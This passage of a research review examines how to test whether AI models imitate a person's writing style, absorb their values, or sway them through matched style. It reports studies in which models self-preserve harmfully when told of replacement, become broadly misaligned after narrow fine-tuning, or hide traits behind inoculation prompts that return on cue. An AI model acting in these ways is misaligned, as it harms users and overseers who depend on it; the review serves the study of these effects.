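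One solution is to keep the content constant. Zeng and Nini chose a single source text for each type of writing and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of every target author, so differences in subject could not explain differences in score. Another solution is to change how the verifier learns. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a training method that shows the verifier two texts by one author and a third by someone else. If the third text comes from the same conversation, the topic does not help the verifier identify which text has a different author.

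Researchers can also hide content words from the program. But *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats whether style and content can be separated at all as an open question, and Grieve's comparison of two newspaper columnists suggests that they cannot be separated completely. Maya can at least test whether a verifier finds her work emails more similar to her own email about a holiday than to Priya's email about work, as a good verifier should.

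### YNTP-100

What someone says in everyday messages matters as much as how they say it, and Ding and Ito (2025) tried to measure both in *YNTP-100* (short for "Your Next Token Prediction"). They recruited 100 people to write in English, Chinese or Japanese, with 33 or 34 people per language. For five days, the participants chatted with AI characters in an imaginary shared house. The characters asked a set series of questions, such as how the person would use a large sum of money, and followed up when an answer was incomplete.

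Models could learn from a person's first four days and then had to predict the fifth day's replies. Despite the benchmark's name, the scores are based on complete replies, not token probabilities. Three measures of "substance" compare the meaning and word sequences of the predicted reply with those of the real one. Three measures of "style" cover the reply's length, vocabulary variety and similarity to the person's earlier replies.

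Ding and Ito converted each measure to z-scores, so 0 is the average of the combinations of model and method they tested. These are four of the best results, with a prompt that contained nothing about the user for comparison:

| Model and method | Substance | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, samples and reasoning about style | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
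| Claude Sonnet 4, samples and reasoning about style | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, samples only | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini, nothing about the user | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Fine-tuning ranked first, but the z-scores show only that it beat the other methods. The original English figures also show that much of what GPT-4o mini learned from fine-tuning was how briefly the speakers reply. Its replies became much closer in length to the real ones, with the average ratio of the shorter to the longer rising from 0.24 to 0.63. The overlap in word sequences rose from 0.008 to 0.028, where 1 would be a perfect match, and similarity in meaning fell from 0.43 to 0.38.

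The other style measures are weak too. The vocabulary measure gives higher scores for variety even if the real person repeats the same few words. Similarity to earlier replies depends partly on meaning, so it mixes style with topic.

Ding and Ito give examples of high style scores that mislead. One participant wrote, "yep making routine respectively is good for ours/". The model predicted "yeah true." and got five out of five for style, although it left out the participant's point. The study had no human judges, and its leaderboard does not show how another participant's real replies would have scored.

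### A language model as judge

Language models are a popular substitute for human readers because they can compare two texts in seconds and explain their choice. Sawant's judge first listed five traits of each blogger's style and then checked texts for them. The bloggers' own posts showed 43% of the traits, while imitations based on a model's description of the blogger showed 54%. The imitations scored higher because the list and the description were both produced by a model picking out noticeable traits. The lists were also unstable, as a new list for the same blogger overlapped with the old one by only 22% on average.

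The judge also assessed whether the same person could have written two texts. It marked 30% of the bloggers' real posts as possible matches, compared with 7% of posts by other bloggers and 36% of the imitations from the most successful prompt. It was therefore better at distinguishing bloggers from each other than from their imitations.

Formatting can also influence a judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings or bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose it 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A judge with this bias could give a draft a lower score for being as plain as Maya's real emails.

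Newer models can be good at recognising writers they already know. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to name the author of a text from that text alone. When it answered, it was right for about 56% of short stories by writers whose names it knew and 0.7% of those by writers whose names it did not. For Reddit posts, the figures were 44% and 4%. Naming one person out of everybody is much harder than comparing a draft with samples, so these models may still be useful judges for Maya. But judging imitations of famous novelists well would not show that they could judge imitations of her.

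### What human readers can tell

Wang and colleagues concluded that chatbots still struggle to imitate everyday authors. An experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues seems to conflict with this finding, because readers ended up preferring a model's imitations to those of trained writers.

The experiment covered 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. The human imitators and the chatbots received the same excerpts, description of the author's style and outline of what to write. The judges were 28 expert readers, who had written the human imitations but never judged their own, and 516 general readers with college degrees. They saw two imitations, and those judging style also saw an original passage by the author.

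The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic than they are. A ratio of 8.16 in favour of the fine-tuned model corresponds to a 74% chance that an expert would choose its text. Converting all the ratios in this way gives the following chances of choosing the AI text:

| | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, prompted chatbots | 29% | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 80% |
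| Quality, prompted chatbots | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 58% | 70% |

The training method explains much of the apparent conflict. Wang and colleagues tested only prompting, and expert readers also rejected prompted imitations. Both studies used GPTZero, a program that detects AI writing, with consistent results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, even with samples in the prompt, it classified fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's news articles, blogs and forum posts as human, and 17% of its emails. In the reader experiment, it flagged 91% of the prompted texts as AI-written and none of the fine-tuned ones. A detector can show only that a text looks human, so the experts' judgements of style are needed to show that it resembles a particular author's writing.

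The choice of authors also matters, but it is harder to say how much. A famous novelist has a large body of carefully edited work, some of which the model has probably seen before. Prompted imitations of the same authors did badly with experts, so fame was not enough by itself, but it may have made fine-tuning more effective. Gupta and Ishihara found that reviewers with consistent styles were easier to imitate than others, while reviewers with distinctive styles were not. Maya writes differently to her sister and to her bank, so she may be harder to imitate than a novelist with one recognisable voice.

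The results also depend heavily on who is judging. General readers saw no overall difference in style between prompted chatbots and human imitators, but experts strongly favoured the humans. Experts also agreed with one another much more about the style of the prompted texts, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while general readers scored 0.10. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons that experts and a smaller group of general readers gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional effect, while experts discussed voice, imagery and sentence structure. A preference for the text that is easier to follow does not really measure how closely it matches a particular writer's style.

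The two studies also used different standards. The readers chose only which of two imitations was closer to the author, so a model can be chosen and still fail an authorship test. A trial that trained models on private individuals' writing and used judges who know them well would be more relevant to Maya. The closest so far is the small Panza test with people who knew the supposed sender.

### The user's verdict and the user's edits

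Although Maya is a better judge of her own preferences than any program, she may misjudge her own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 81 people edited chatbot drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and then rated how well the results represented their style. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with LUAR's measurements. On average, they rated their edited drafts as highly as texts they had written alone.

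The participants may have missed traces of the chatbot, or LUAR may have measured habits they did not care about. If Maya only wants drafts she is happy to send, her opinion is what counts. Her opinion is weaker evidence that Tom would believe she wrote a draft, because he may notice different things.

Personalisation can also make people feel that a text is theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) found that suggestions adapted to a writer's style raised the writer's sense of ownership by about 0.43 points and the share of AI text in the result by about 5 percentage points, though neither figure directly measures resemblance. A more reliable way to get Maya's verdict would be to mix the model's drafts with emails she has forgotten writing and ask her which are hers.

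Her edits provide another measure, the word error rate, which is the number of words she inserts, deletes or replaces divided by the length of a reference text, here the final version. Suppose the model writes "hi tom. sorry, but friday won't work. weds as agreed?" and she changes "sorry, but" to "right, so". She has replaced two words in a ten-word email, so the rate is 0.2.

This measure detects problems that matter in practice but does not distinguish between them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, participants said they had corrected facts in about 31% of the drafts, and some of their other changes were purely a matter of taste, such as replacing "cozy" with "comfortable". Changing "won't work" to "works" is also a small edit, but it reverses Maya's decision. A low rate may mean only that she was tired or thought the draft was good enough.

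### Checking a claim that a model "sounds like" someone

- What are the comparison scores? Look for results from the person's own unseen writing, from other people's writing, and from the same model without any personal samples or training.
- Did the developer keep the test texts, and near-copies of them, out of training? For a model in daily use, the test should include recent writing.
- Could the topic have given the author away? The requests should also avoid the person's own wording.
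- How many sentences and distinctive phrases did the model copy from the samples?
- Is the person a private individual or a published author whom the model may already know?
- Who judged the result? Expert readers, general readers, acquaintances and the person may all disagree. If a program was the judge, the developer should not have trained the model on that program's scores or shown it the judge's list of traits.
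- Do at least two different kinds of measure agree, such as an authorship program and a blind test with people who know the writer?
- Does the match hold for each kind of writing the person does?
- Did the replies make the person's point? "yeah true." got full marks for style.

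## Testing whether the person's values come with the style

A model could pass all of these checks and still accept a job that Maya would turn down. The emulation proposals depend on a model learning her aims as well as her wording. Measures of style cannot show whether it has learned her aims, so someone has to compare its decisions with hers.

### Two expectations about what a model learns

There is good reason to expect values to come with the style. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a language model has to keep track of what each of them wants. Continuing Maya's emails plausibly should likewise require keeping track of what she wants.

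A person's values may not come with their style, because many sets of values fit the same text. Maya's emails show that she refuses rush jobs, but they may not show why.

Medical ethicists debate the same problem, because doctors sometimes have to treat patients who can no longer say what they want. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the idea of fine-tuning a model on such a patient's own data to predict which treatment the patient would have chosen. They have not finished or formally tested a prototype, but they point to a similar system, built with somewhat different methods, that predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy. That is at least as high as typical estimates of the accuracy of relatives and others who usually make the guess.

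They also cite a study in which a model personalised with interviews reached about 85% accuracy. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that this figure is the model's accuracy divided by people's accuracy in reproducing their own earlier answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model that gets 68% right scores 85%.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the model in that study had the interviews in its prompt, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning. Her main objection is that if a patient's messages contain clear evidence about the decision, the family would do better to read those messages, with their dates and context. If they contain none, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and present its guess in the patient's voice. She would instead use software to find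 the relevant messages and show them word for word.

The dilemma is less clear-cut than she suggests, because many small choices might together reveal a preference that no single message states, and a model might combine them better than a relative could. But she is right that nobody could tell from the model's answer whether it had done so.

### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation of how training on style could change a model's values. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a wide range of characters, real and fictional. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect training on a given answer to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. For instance, training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to answer that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth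 century.

The same could happen with Maya's style if some kinds of people write that way more than others. Suppose that a short, lower-case refusal is 1.2 times as likely to come from someone who rarely forgives a broken agreement as from someone who usually does. One email is almost worthless as evidence. If 20 such emails counted as independent evidence, they would shift the odds by a factor of

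1.2²⁰ ≈ 38

This example shows how a model could become less forgiving without being trained on any emails about forgiveness. It also shows how the model could be wrong about Maya, because the ratio describes people who write like her, and she may be an exception. The figures are invented, and training does not literally carry out this calculation.

The best evidence for this account comes from emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after training on narrow data. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how researchers trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice on car maintenance. When they asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

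The researchers then broke the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature became much more active after training on incorrect answers. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. A model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code returned to a misalignment score of zero after training on just 120 examples of secure code. This fits the idea that the earlier training had selected a character the model could already imitate, since a newly learned character would presumably take more training to remove.

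Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. The training data in these experiments had wrong or harmful content, so the experiments cannot show what style does by itself.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

One researcher tested style more directly by having GPT-4o mini rewrite 848 excerpts from *Evolution*, an essay by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A model that checked the rewrites for political bias rated almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. The researcher then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rewrites and gave it the political compass test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic scale and a social one. Over ten runs, its answers were significantly more authoritarian than those of the original GPT-4.1. Training on an equal mix of rewrites and originals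 made the shift smaller but did not remove it.

This is good evidence that style can shift a model's politics, but weaker evidence about private individuals such as Maya. GPT-4.1's training data included a great deal about Trump and nothing about Maya, so Trump's style could have cued opinions the model already associated with him. It is also hard to tell whether the shift had anything to do with Trump in particular without a comparison model trained on another loud style.

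Another researcher tested this with swearing. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about Wikipedia topics, and a second model rewrote the answers to include profanity while keeping the facts. Two models screened out rewrites that were hostile or inaccurate, which left about 2,000. After training on them, Llama gave many answers that an automated judge rated as badly misaligned. The researcher read the 75 worst-rated answers and found only 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 more that were selfish. But a model trained on the original answers gave no malicious ones. Most of the rest were what one might expect from a person who swears a lot. The judge had treated rudeness as a moral failing, even after the researcher told it to ignore profanity.

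Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) provide the most useful comparison in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote accurate answers to 100 questions about food safety, then rewrote them with the same content in the voice of a wellness magazine, which contrasted the pure with the contaminated. They trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each version and tested how firmly the models pushed back against users with dangerous delusions. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, the model trained on the wellness voice scored 0.58, and a third model, trained on false answers, scored 0.10. When a user blamed a new 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, while the wellness model sympathised and said it was understandable that the user wanted to take decisive action.

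Graham and colleagues also scored how credulous or "wellness-coded" the models' answers were. On health questions, the score rose by 0.49 with the wellness voice and changed by only 0.06 with the plain answers. But a wellness voice could raise this score by itself, and the score rose by 0.27 even on unrelated control questions, so the drop in pushback is better evidence that the model's behaviour had changed. That evidence is also imperfect, because talk of purity and contamination adds an idea as well as a tone, and the content was therefore not perfectly constant.

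In another test, they trained models on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about economics, written either in dry academic prose or in ordinary chatbot style. Both styles shifted the models' views on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice, but the chatbot style shifted them less. One possible reason is that a model can learn text in its usual style with less change to its character. If so, a distinctive writer like Maya has more reason to worry about side effects than someone who already writes like a chatbot.

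She could reduce the risk by using a prompt instead of training. Putting five of the right-leaning training examples in the prompt produced most of the shift on economics but little of it on most other subjects. Adding an equal amount of general assistant data to the training set also helped, though not reliably. With that data added, the model trained on left-leaning answers kept about half of its shift, while the one trained on right-leaning answers kept a significant shift in only 2 of 10 subjects.

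### When the model becomes somebody else

A model's values may change without moving closer to Maya's. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team, one using 99 teams from the American South and the other using 98 from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

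Both models' political answers changed a lot, but in much the same way. Both expressed more support for gun rights, and both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original model almost always answered 9. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, the low ratings would have looked like a regional stereotype. When asked to explain its support for abortion, the coastal model once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the models may have become less coherent, or may have learned to express opinions of any kind.

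In other cases the model does seem to pick up a stereotype. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational answers about music, written in the character of a conservative, working-class American who loves country songs. The trained model scored 0.65 on a test for hard-right views, compared with 0.09 for the original, and gave answers that many people with those tastes would find repellent.

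Training a model on harmless but unusual tastes can be enough to misalign it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on niche preferences in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, whereas a model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associates such answers with malice. Whatever the reason, a decent person with odd tastes could end up with a model that behaves less decently than they do.

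For Maya, the likely stereotype is milder. If people who refuse work in a few lower-case words tend to be brusque, her model may be brusque with Tom when he needs the drawings for his father's funeral. An evaluator who checked only whether the model's behavior had changed would find a change, and might mistake it for evidence that the model had learned her values.

### How well digital twins predict decisions

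In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several digital twins of a volunteer who gave them ten years of private messages. One was Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on the messages with a small adapter. Others looked up old messages instead, and some did both. The volunteer and the twins answered 30 everyday questions and 30 about opinions and preferences. Seven friends of the volunteer and five strangers ranked the answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's.

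The friends most often ranked the real answers first, but the strangers preferred some of the twins' answers. In the friends' rankings, fine-tuning helped mainly with everyday chat, while looking up old messages helped more with opinions. The twins that combined the two methods did best.

When asked whether they preferred big or small cities, the volunteer chose big ones, for the variety of people. The fine-tuned twin replied that both had their appeal and asked, "What about you?" A twin that also looked up old messages said that small cities were too slow. In this case, fine-tuning taught the model how the volunteer chats but not what they would choose.

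This study is the closest to Maya's situation, but it involved only one person and one small model. Because the friends ranked whole answers, style may have influenced their choices even on questions of opinion.

Peng and colleagues ran a far larger test, with twins that had more direct information about people's values than most email archives contain. Each twin was a copy of GPT-4.1 whose prompt included one person's answers to over 500 questions about personality, economic preferences and so on. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. For a person's answer h and a twin's answer t, the accuracy was

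1 − |h − t| / (range of the scale)

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher.

| What the model had to work with | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
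|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins had a higher correlation than models given only facts such as age, income and political party, but they were no more accurate, since a difference of 0.002 is well within chance. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen using the example of two people with similar demographics who rate themselves 2 and 4. A model given only the demographics answers 3 for both. The full twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point each time.

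The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of the demographics-only models and 0.252 from those of the real people. So the 500 answers had mostly adjusted a demographic stereotype. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education or income, and for people whose politics were far from the centre.

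Better models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, and neither did fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the survey data. The best correlation from any version was 0.232. A written summary about a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well, which suggests that the amount of information was not the main limitation.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the survey data, had reported much more encouraging results, with accuracy reaching 87% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. The two findings are compatible because a twin can get a high score by predicting what most people would say. In the later study, random answers scored 0.629, and a model given no information about the participants scored 0.734.

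Personal writing seems to be an even harder source to learn from. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models did not consistently predict people's answers better with the posts than without them, or better than random draws from the general population's answers. Longer samples of posts did not reliably help. Predictions were worst for people with very high or very low scores, the people a personal model most needs to get right. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual trait scores instead of the posts, it turned at least some of the traits into suitable answers, so its main difficulty was working out what the person was like.

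These models are old, and all of them relied on prompts. But training on a person's writing might not have produced better evidence. *Personality Latents* (2026), which describes a way of adapting a model to one person's posts, warns that software that detects personality in the output may be responding to topic or vocabulary. A model that copied Maya's words could score well on such a test without sharing any of her traits.

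### Identical training, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed experimentally that one set of examples can teach two different values. They trained one copy of the base version of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a love of American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on conversations that expressed those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie.

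On average over four training runs, the first model went on to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the conversations about cheese showed weaker versions of the same values, so the conversations strengthened whichever explanation the documents gave.

This could happen to Maya even if no one writes such documents. A general model's training data already includes millions of explanations for why people turn down work, and training the model on her refusals may strengthen the most common one. To avoid this, she could write down her real reasons, train the model on documents that discuss them, and only then train it on her emails.

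Nobody has reported trying this with an individual's values, but Li and colleagues used it to teach safety principles. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent encounters information that it is about to be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful. Training on documents and example conversations reduced the rate of harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 5%.

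How the principles were written also mattered. When the documents contained only rules, the same model twisted its own policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. Maya would probably do better to write "i say no to rush jobs because i always end up redoing them for free" than to list the jobs she has refused. But if this worked, the model would have learned her values from that statement, and her emails would only have shown it how to act on them.

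### Limiting what spreads

If a model only drafts emails, Maya might instead want it to learn her style and keep its original judgement. Inoculation prompting might do this. Tan and colleagues train a model on examples with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when people use the model.

In their simplest example, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English and still often used capitals. Inoculating it against capitals instead had the reverse effect.

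The training loss likely explains this. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.05 without the instruction, for an error of 3.0, and 0.9 with it, for an error of 0.1. With the instruction, the error is already low, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The error on the capitals is still high, so the model learns to use them.

The same method works against emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks and unpopular tastes, and each model still learned its narrow behaviour. In the insecure code tests, instructions that described the problem worked, but a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the problem failed.

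To keep Maya's opinions out of her drafting model, a developer might begin each training example with "You share the opinions of the person who wrote this email." The instruction would account for the opinions and leave the style to be learned. But it might also make her style less surprising, so the model would learn less of it. Tan and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-4.1, which learned to write in capitals less well when they inoculated it against writing in Spanish. A developer also has to know which trait to name, and some of the side effects described above would have been hard to guess.

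Inoculation may also hide a trait without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests models whose training data could lead them to identify as Hitler. After training with one inoculation prompt, none of them did so without a system prompt, but the rate was 90% when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back. The same models gave misaligned answers 2% of the time without a system prompt and up to 13% with certain other system prompts.

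It is hard to predict which prompts will bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the best predictor was how closely the model's internal state under a prompt resembled its state during training. Similarity of wording predicted this less well. The experiments covered only two behaviours in one family of models, but they suggest that Maya could not make her model safe by avoiding phrases that look like the instruction.

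### A test for Maya's model

To find out whether her model has learned her values, Maya needs to compare it with at least three others built from the same original model, using the same cases for each.

| Comparison model | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|
| The original, without any personal training | Whether training changed the decisions |
| The original, trained in the same way on Priya's emails | Whether the change is specific to Maya |
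| The original, with a page by Maya about her values in its prompt | Whether training on her emails works better than telling the model what she cares about |

Terry's experiment shows why Priya's model is needed as a control. If Priya's model agrees with Maya as often as Maya's own model does, and both agree with her more often than the original model does, the training has probably taught them how freelancers make decisions. The page of values may be the hardest baseline to beat, since written summaries did as well as complete survey answers in Peng and colleagues' study.

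The cases should include real requests that Maya received recently and kept out of the training data, as well as invented ones in which her habits conflict with her aims, like the funeral. Earp and colleagues recommend a similar method for medical predictions, in which people who can still decide for themselves respond to hypothetical scenarios. Maya should write down her own decisions before she sees any of the models' answers, in case a well-written answer persuades her.

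Each case should be worded neutrally, and the models should choose between fixed options such as "accept" and "refuse", so that nobody has to judge their prose and their style cannot affect their scores. The options should also appear in both orders. If Maya refuses 60% of the requests, a model that always refuses will agree with her 60% of the time, so the results should show acceptances and refusals separately.

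She should also answer some of the cases again a month later, because her own mistakes limit how often a model can be expected to agree with her. Suppose she has a settled preference in every case but gives the wrong answer by accident 10% of the time. She will repeat her earlier answer in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the cases, while a model that knew her settled preferences perfectly would agree with her in 90%.

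Small differences between the models will be hard to interpret. Suppose Maya's model agrees with her on 66% of 200 decisions, and Priya's model agrees with her on 62% of another 200. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.048

The standard error of the difference is 4.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 4-point difference itself. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +13 points. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 40% of the time. Maya would need roughly 1,100 decisions per model for a 4-point difference to reach the usual threshold for significance, and about twice as many to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Few people have made that many comparable decisions, let alone written them down.

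She can detect a smaller difference with 200 cases by giving both models the same ones and comparing them only on the cases where just one matches her decision. A difference of 4 points means that her model matches her in 8 more of these cases than the other model does. If there are 20 such cases, split 14 to 6, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. If there are only 10, split 9 to 1, the figure is about 2%. This calculation covers only the two models she tested, and training again on the same emails might produce a model that decides differently. She should therefore train each model several times, as Li and colleagues did, and check that the difference persists.

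## Testing whether a matched style helps users or sways them

A model could influence Maya's decisions by answering her in her own style or by showing her a draft in her own voice, whether or not it has learned her values. Suppose she asks whether to charge Tom extra for Friday. An ordinary chatbot answers, "I'd recommend adding a 30% rush fee, since you revised his last rush job without charging." A matched model answers, "right, so. add 30%. you redid the last one for free." The advice and the reason are the same, but Maya might be more likely to follow the matched version.

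A user might follow advice written in her own style because she understands it faster, which would be a benefit. She might also follow it because it sounds like her own thinking, so she checks it less. That trust would be unearned, because the model would phrase bad advice the same way.

Persuasion means changing what someone thinks or does by communicating with them, and it can be honest, as when a model gives Maya a good reason. Manipulation bypasses or exploits her judgement. If a developer made the model match her style because that makes her less careful, that would be manipulation even if every sentence the model wrote were true. She could still make the same bad decision if nobody chose the style for that purpose.

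A good experiment has to record Maya's decisions as well as any answer she gives about whether she trusts the model. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice to act on advice. The two can change separately, so her answer alone would not settle whether the matched style helps or sways her.

### How people match one another

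People often adjust their speech to the person they are talking to. According to communication accommodation theory, which Howard Giles began developing in the 1970s, they speak more like the other person to win approval or be understood, and less like them to keep their distance.

Research on linguistic style matching measures this with function words. Ireland and colleagues (2011) scored each category of function word as

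1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂ + 0.0001)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two people's rates of use, and the small constant prevents division by zero. If pronouns make up 12% of Maya's words and 8% of Tom's, their score for pronouns is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. The average over all the categories is the overall match.

Ireland and colleagues found that style matching predicted whether speed daters wanted to meet again and whether couples stayed together. In 40 speed dates, both people wanted to meet again in 33% of the pairs with above-median matching and 9% of the rest. Among 86 couples who shared their instant messages, 77% of the closely matched couples were still together three months later, compared with 54% of the others. These are big differences in small samples, and they do not show that matching causes attraction. People who like each other may pay closer attention and match more as a result.

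In an earlier study, Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) found style matching in students' online chats and in the Watergate tapes, but the students in well-matched pairs did not rate their conversations as any better.

Chatbots already match their users to some extent. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in real ChatGPT conversations, using the formula

P(the reply has a feature | the message had it) − P(the reply has it)

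For example, if half of all replies contained a word like "not", but 71% did when the user had just used one, the score would be 0.21, which is about what Blevins found for negation in English. Averaged over all types of function word, ChatGPT scored 0.068 and its users scored 0.035, so ChatGPT matched its users about twice as much as they matched it. This imbalance held in all eight languages Blevins studied. In two collections of conversations between people, the scores ranged from 0.020 to 0.036.

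Its score for common nouns was much higher, at 0.442, but part of that may come from staying on topic, since an answer about a car usually has to mention the car. The conversations involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may behave differently. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) suggests that models match their users because most of the documents they learned from had a single author and a consistent style. A chatbot meant to be neutral may already sound slightly like its user, which would make the effect of deliberate matching harder to detect.

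### When a chatbot adopts the user's style

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on each participant's writing and then tested whether that participant followed its advice. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, came closest to matching individuals. They had 162 people chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For about half of them, software counted the function words in the person's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction for the chatbot, such as "Adopt a casual, friendly, and social tone". The other participants talked to a chatbot that stayed friendly and moderately formal.

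People found the fixed style more satisfying and more personal than the adaptive one. They even rated it higher for adapting to them, at 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.74. Brandt and Wang suggest that the changing style made the chatbot seem inconsistent.

The experiment is a weak test of close matching, though, because the two versions matched their users about equally well on average. The adaptive one only kept its match steadier as the conversation went on. The experiment is therefore better evidence about changing a chatbot's instructions at every turn than about matching someone well. A model fine-tuned on Maya's writing would have a steadier style and might avoid the problem. The study also did not test whether people took the chatbot's advice.

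Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested reliance using sociolects, the speech of social groups, rather than idiolects. In the study, 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could use a model's suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

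Speakers of African American English relied slightly less (0.12 standard deviations) on the model when it used their sociolect than when it used standard American English. Speakers of Queer slang relied on the two versions about equally, although the slang version gave them a stronger feeling that somebody was there. One participant said the answers in African American English "felt more like me talking". Another said the model's use of it "sounds like a joke and not natural".

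GPT-4 wrote these phrases in advance, and it produced the Queer slang by imitating celebrities such as RuPaul. Carefully matching one person's style might avoid sounding like a parody, but it might also be more unsettling, because Maya may not want a machine to talk the way she does.

The best evidence on decisions comes from Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?* They asked 240 people to rank three drug companies as investments, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4, and then rank the companies again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers assigned in advance. For half the participants, it adapted its style to their scores on a personality test, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. Independently of this, half the participants received arguments tied to their job, income, age and values.

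Participants noticed both kinds of personalisation, but only the personal arguments reliably changed their decisions. Of the people who heard these arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The first group also said the AI had influenced them more, but did not rate it as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have missed the effect.

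This suggests that a matched style has little influence by itself. But two extraverts can have very different idiolects, and a study of 240 people could miss a small effect. Maya's archive would also contain details about her clients, her fees and her worries, so a model trained on it could easily personalize its arguments as well as its style.

### How much knowing the user adds

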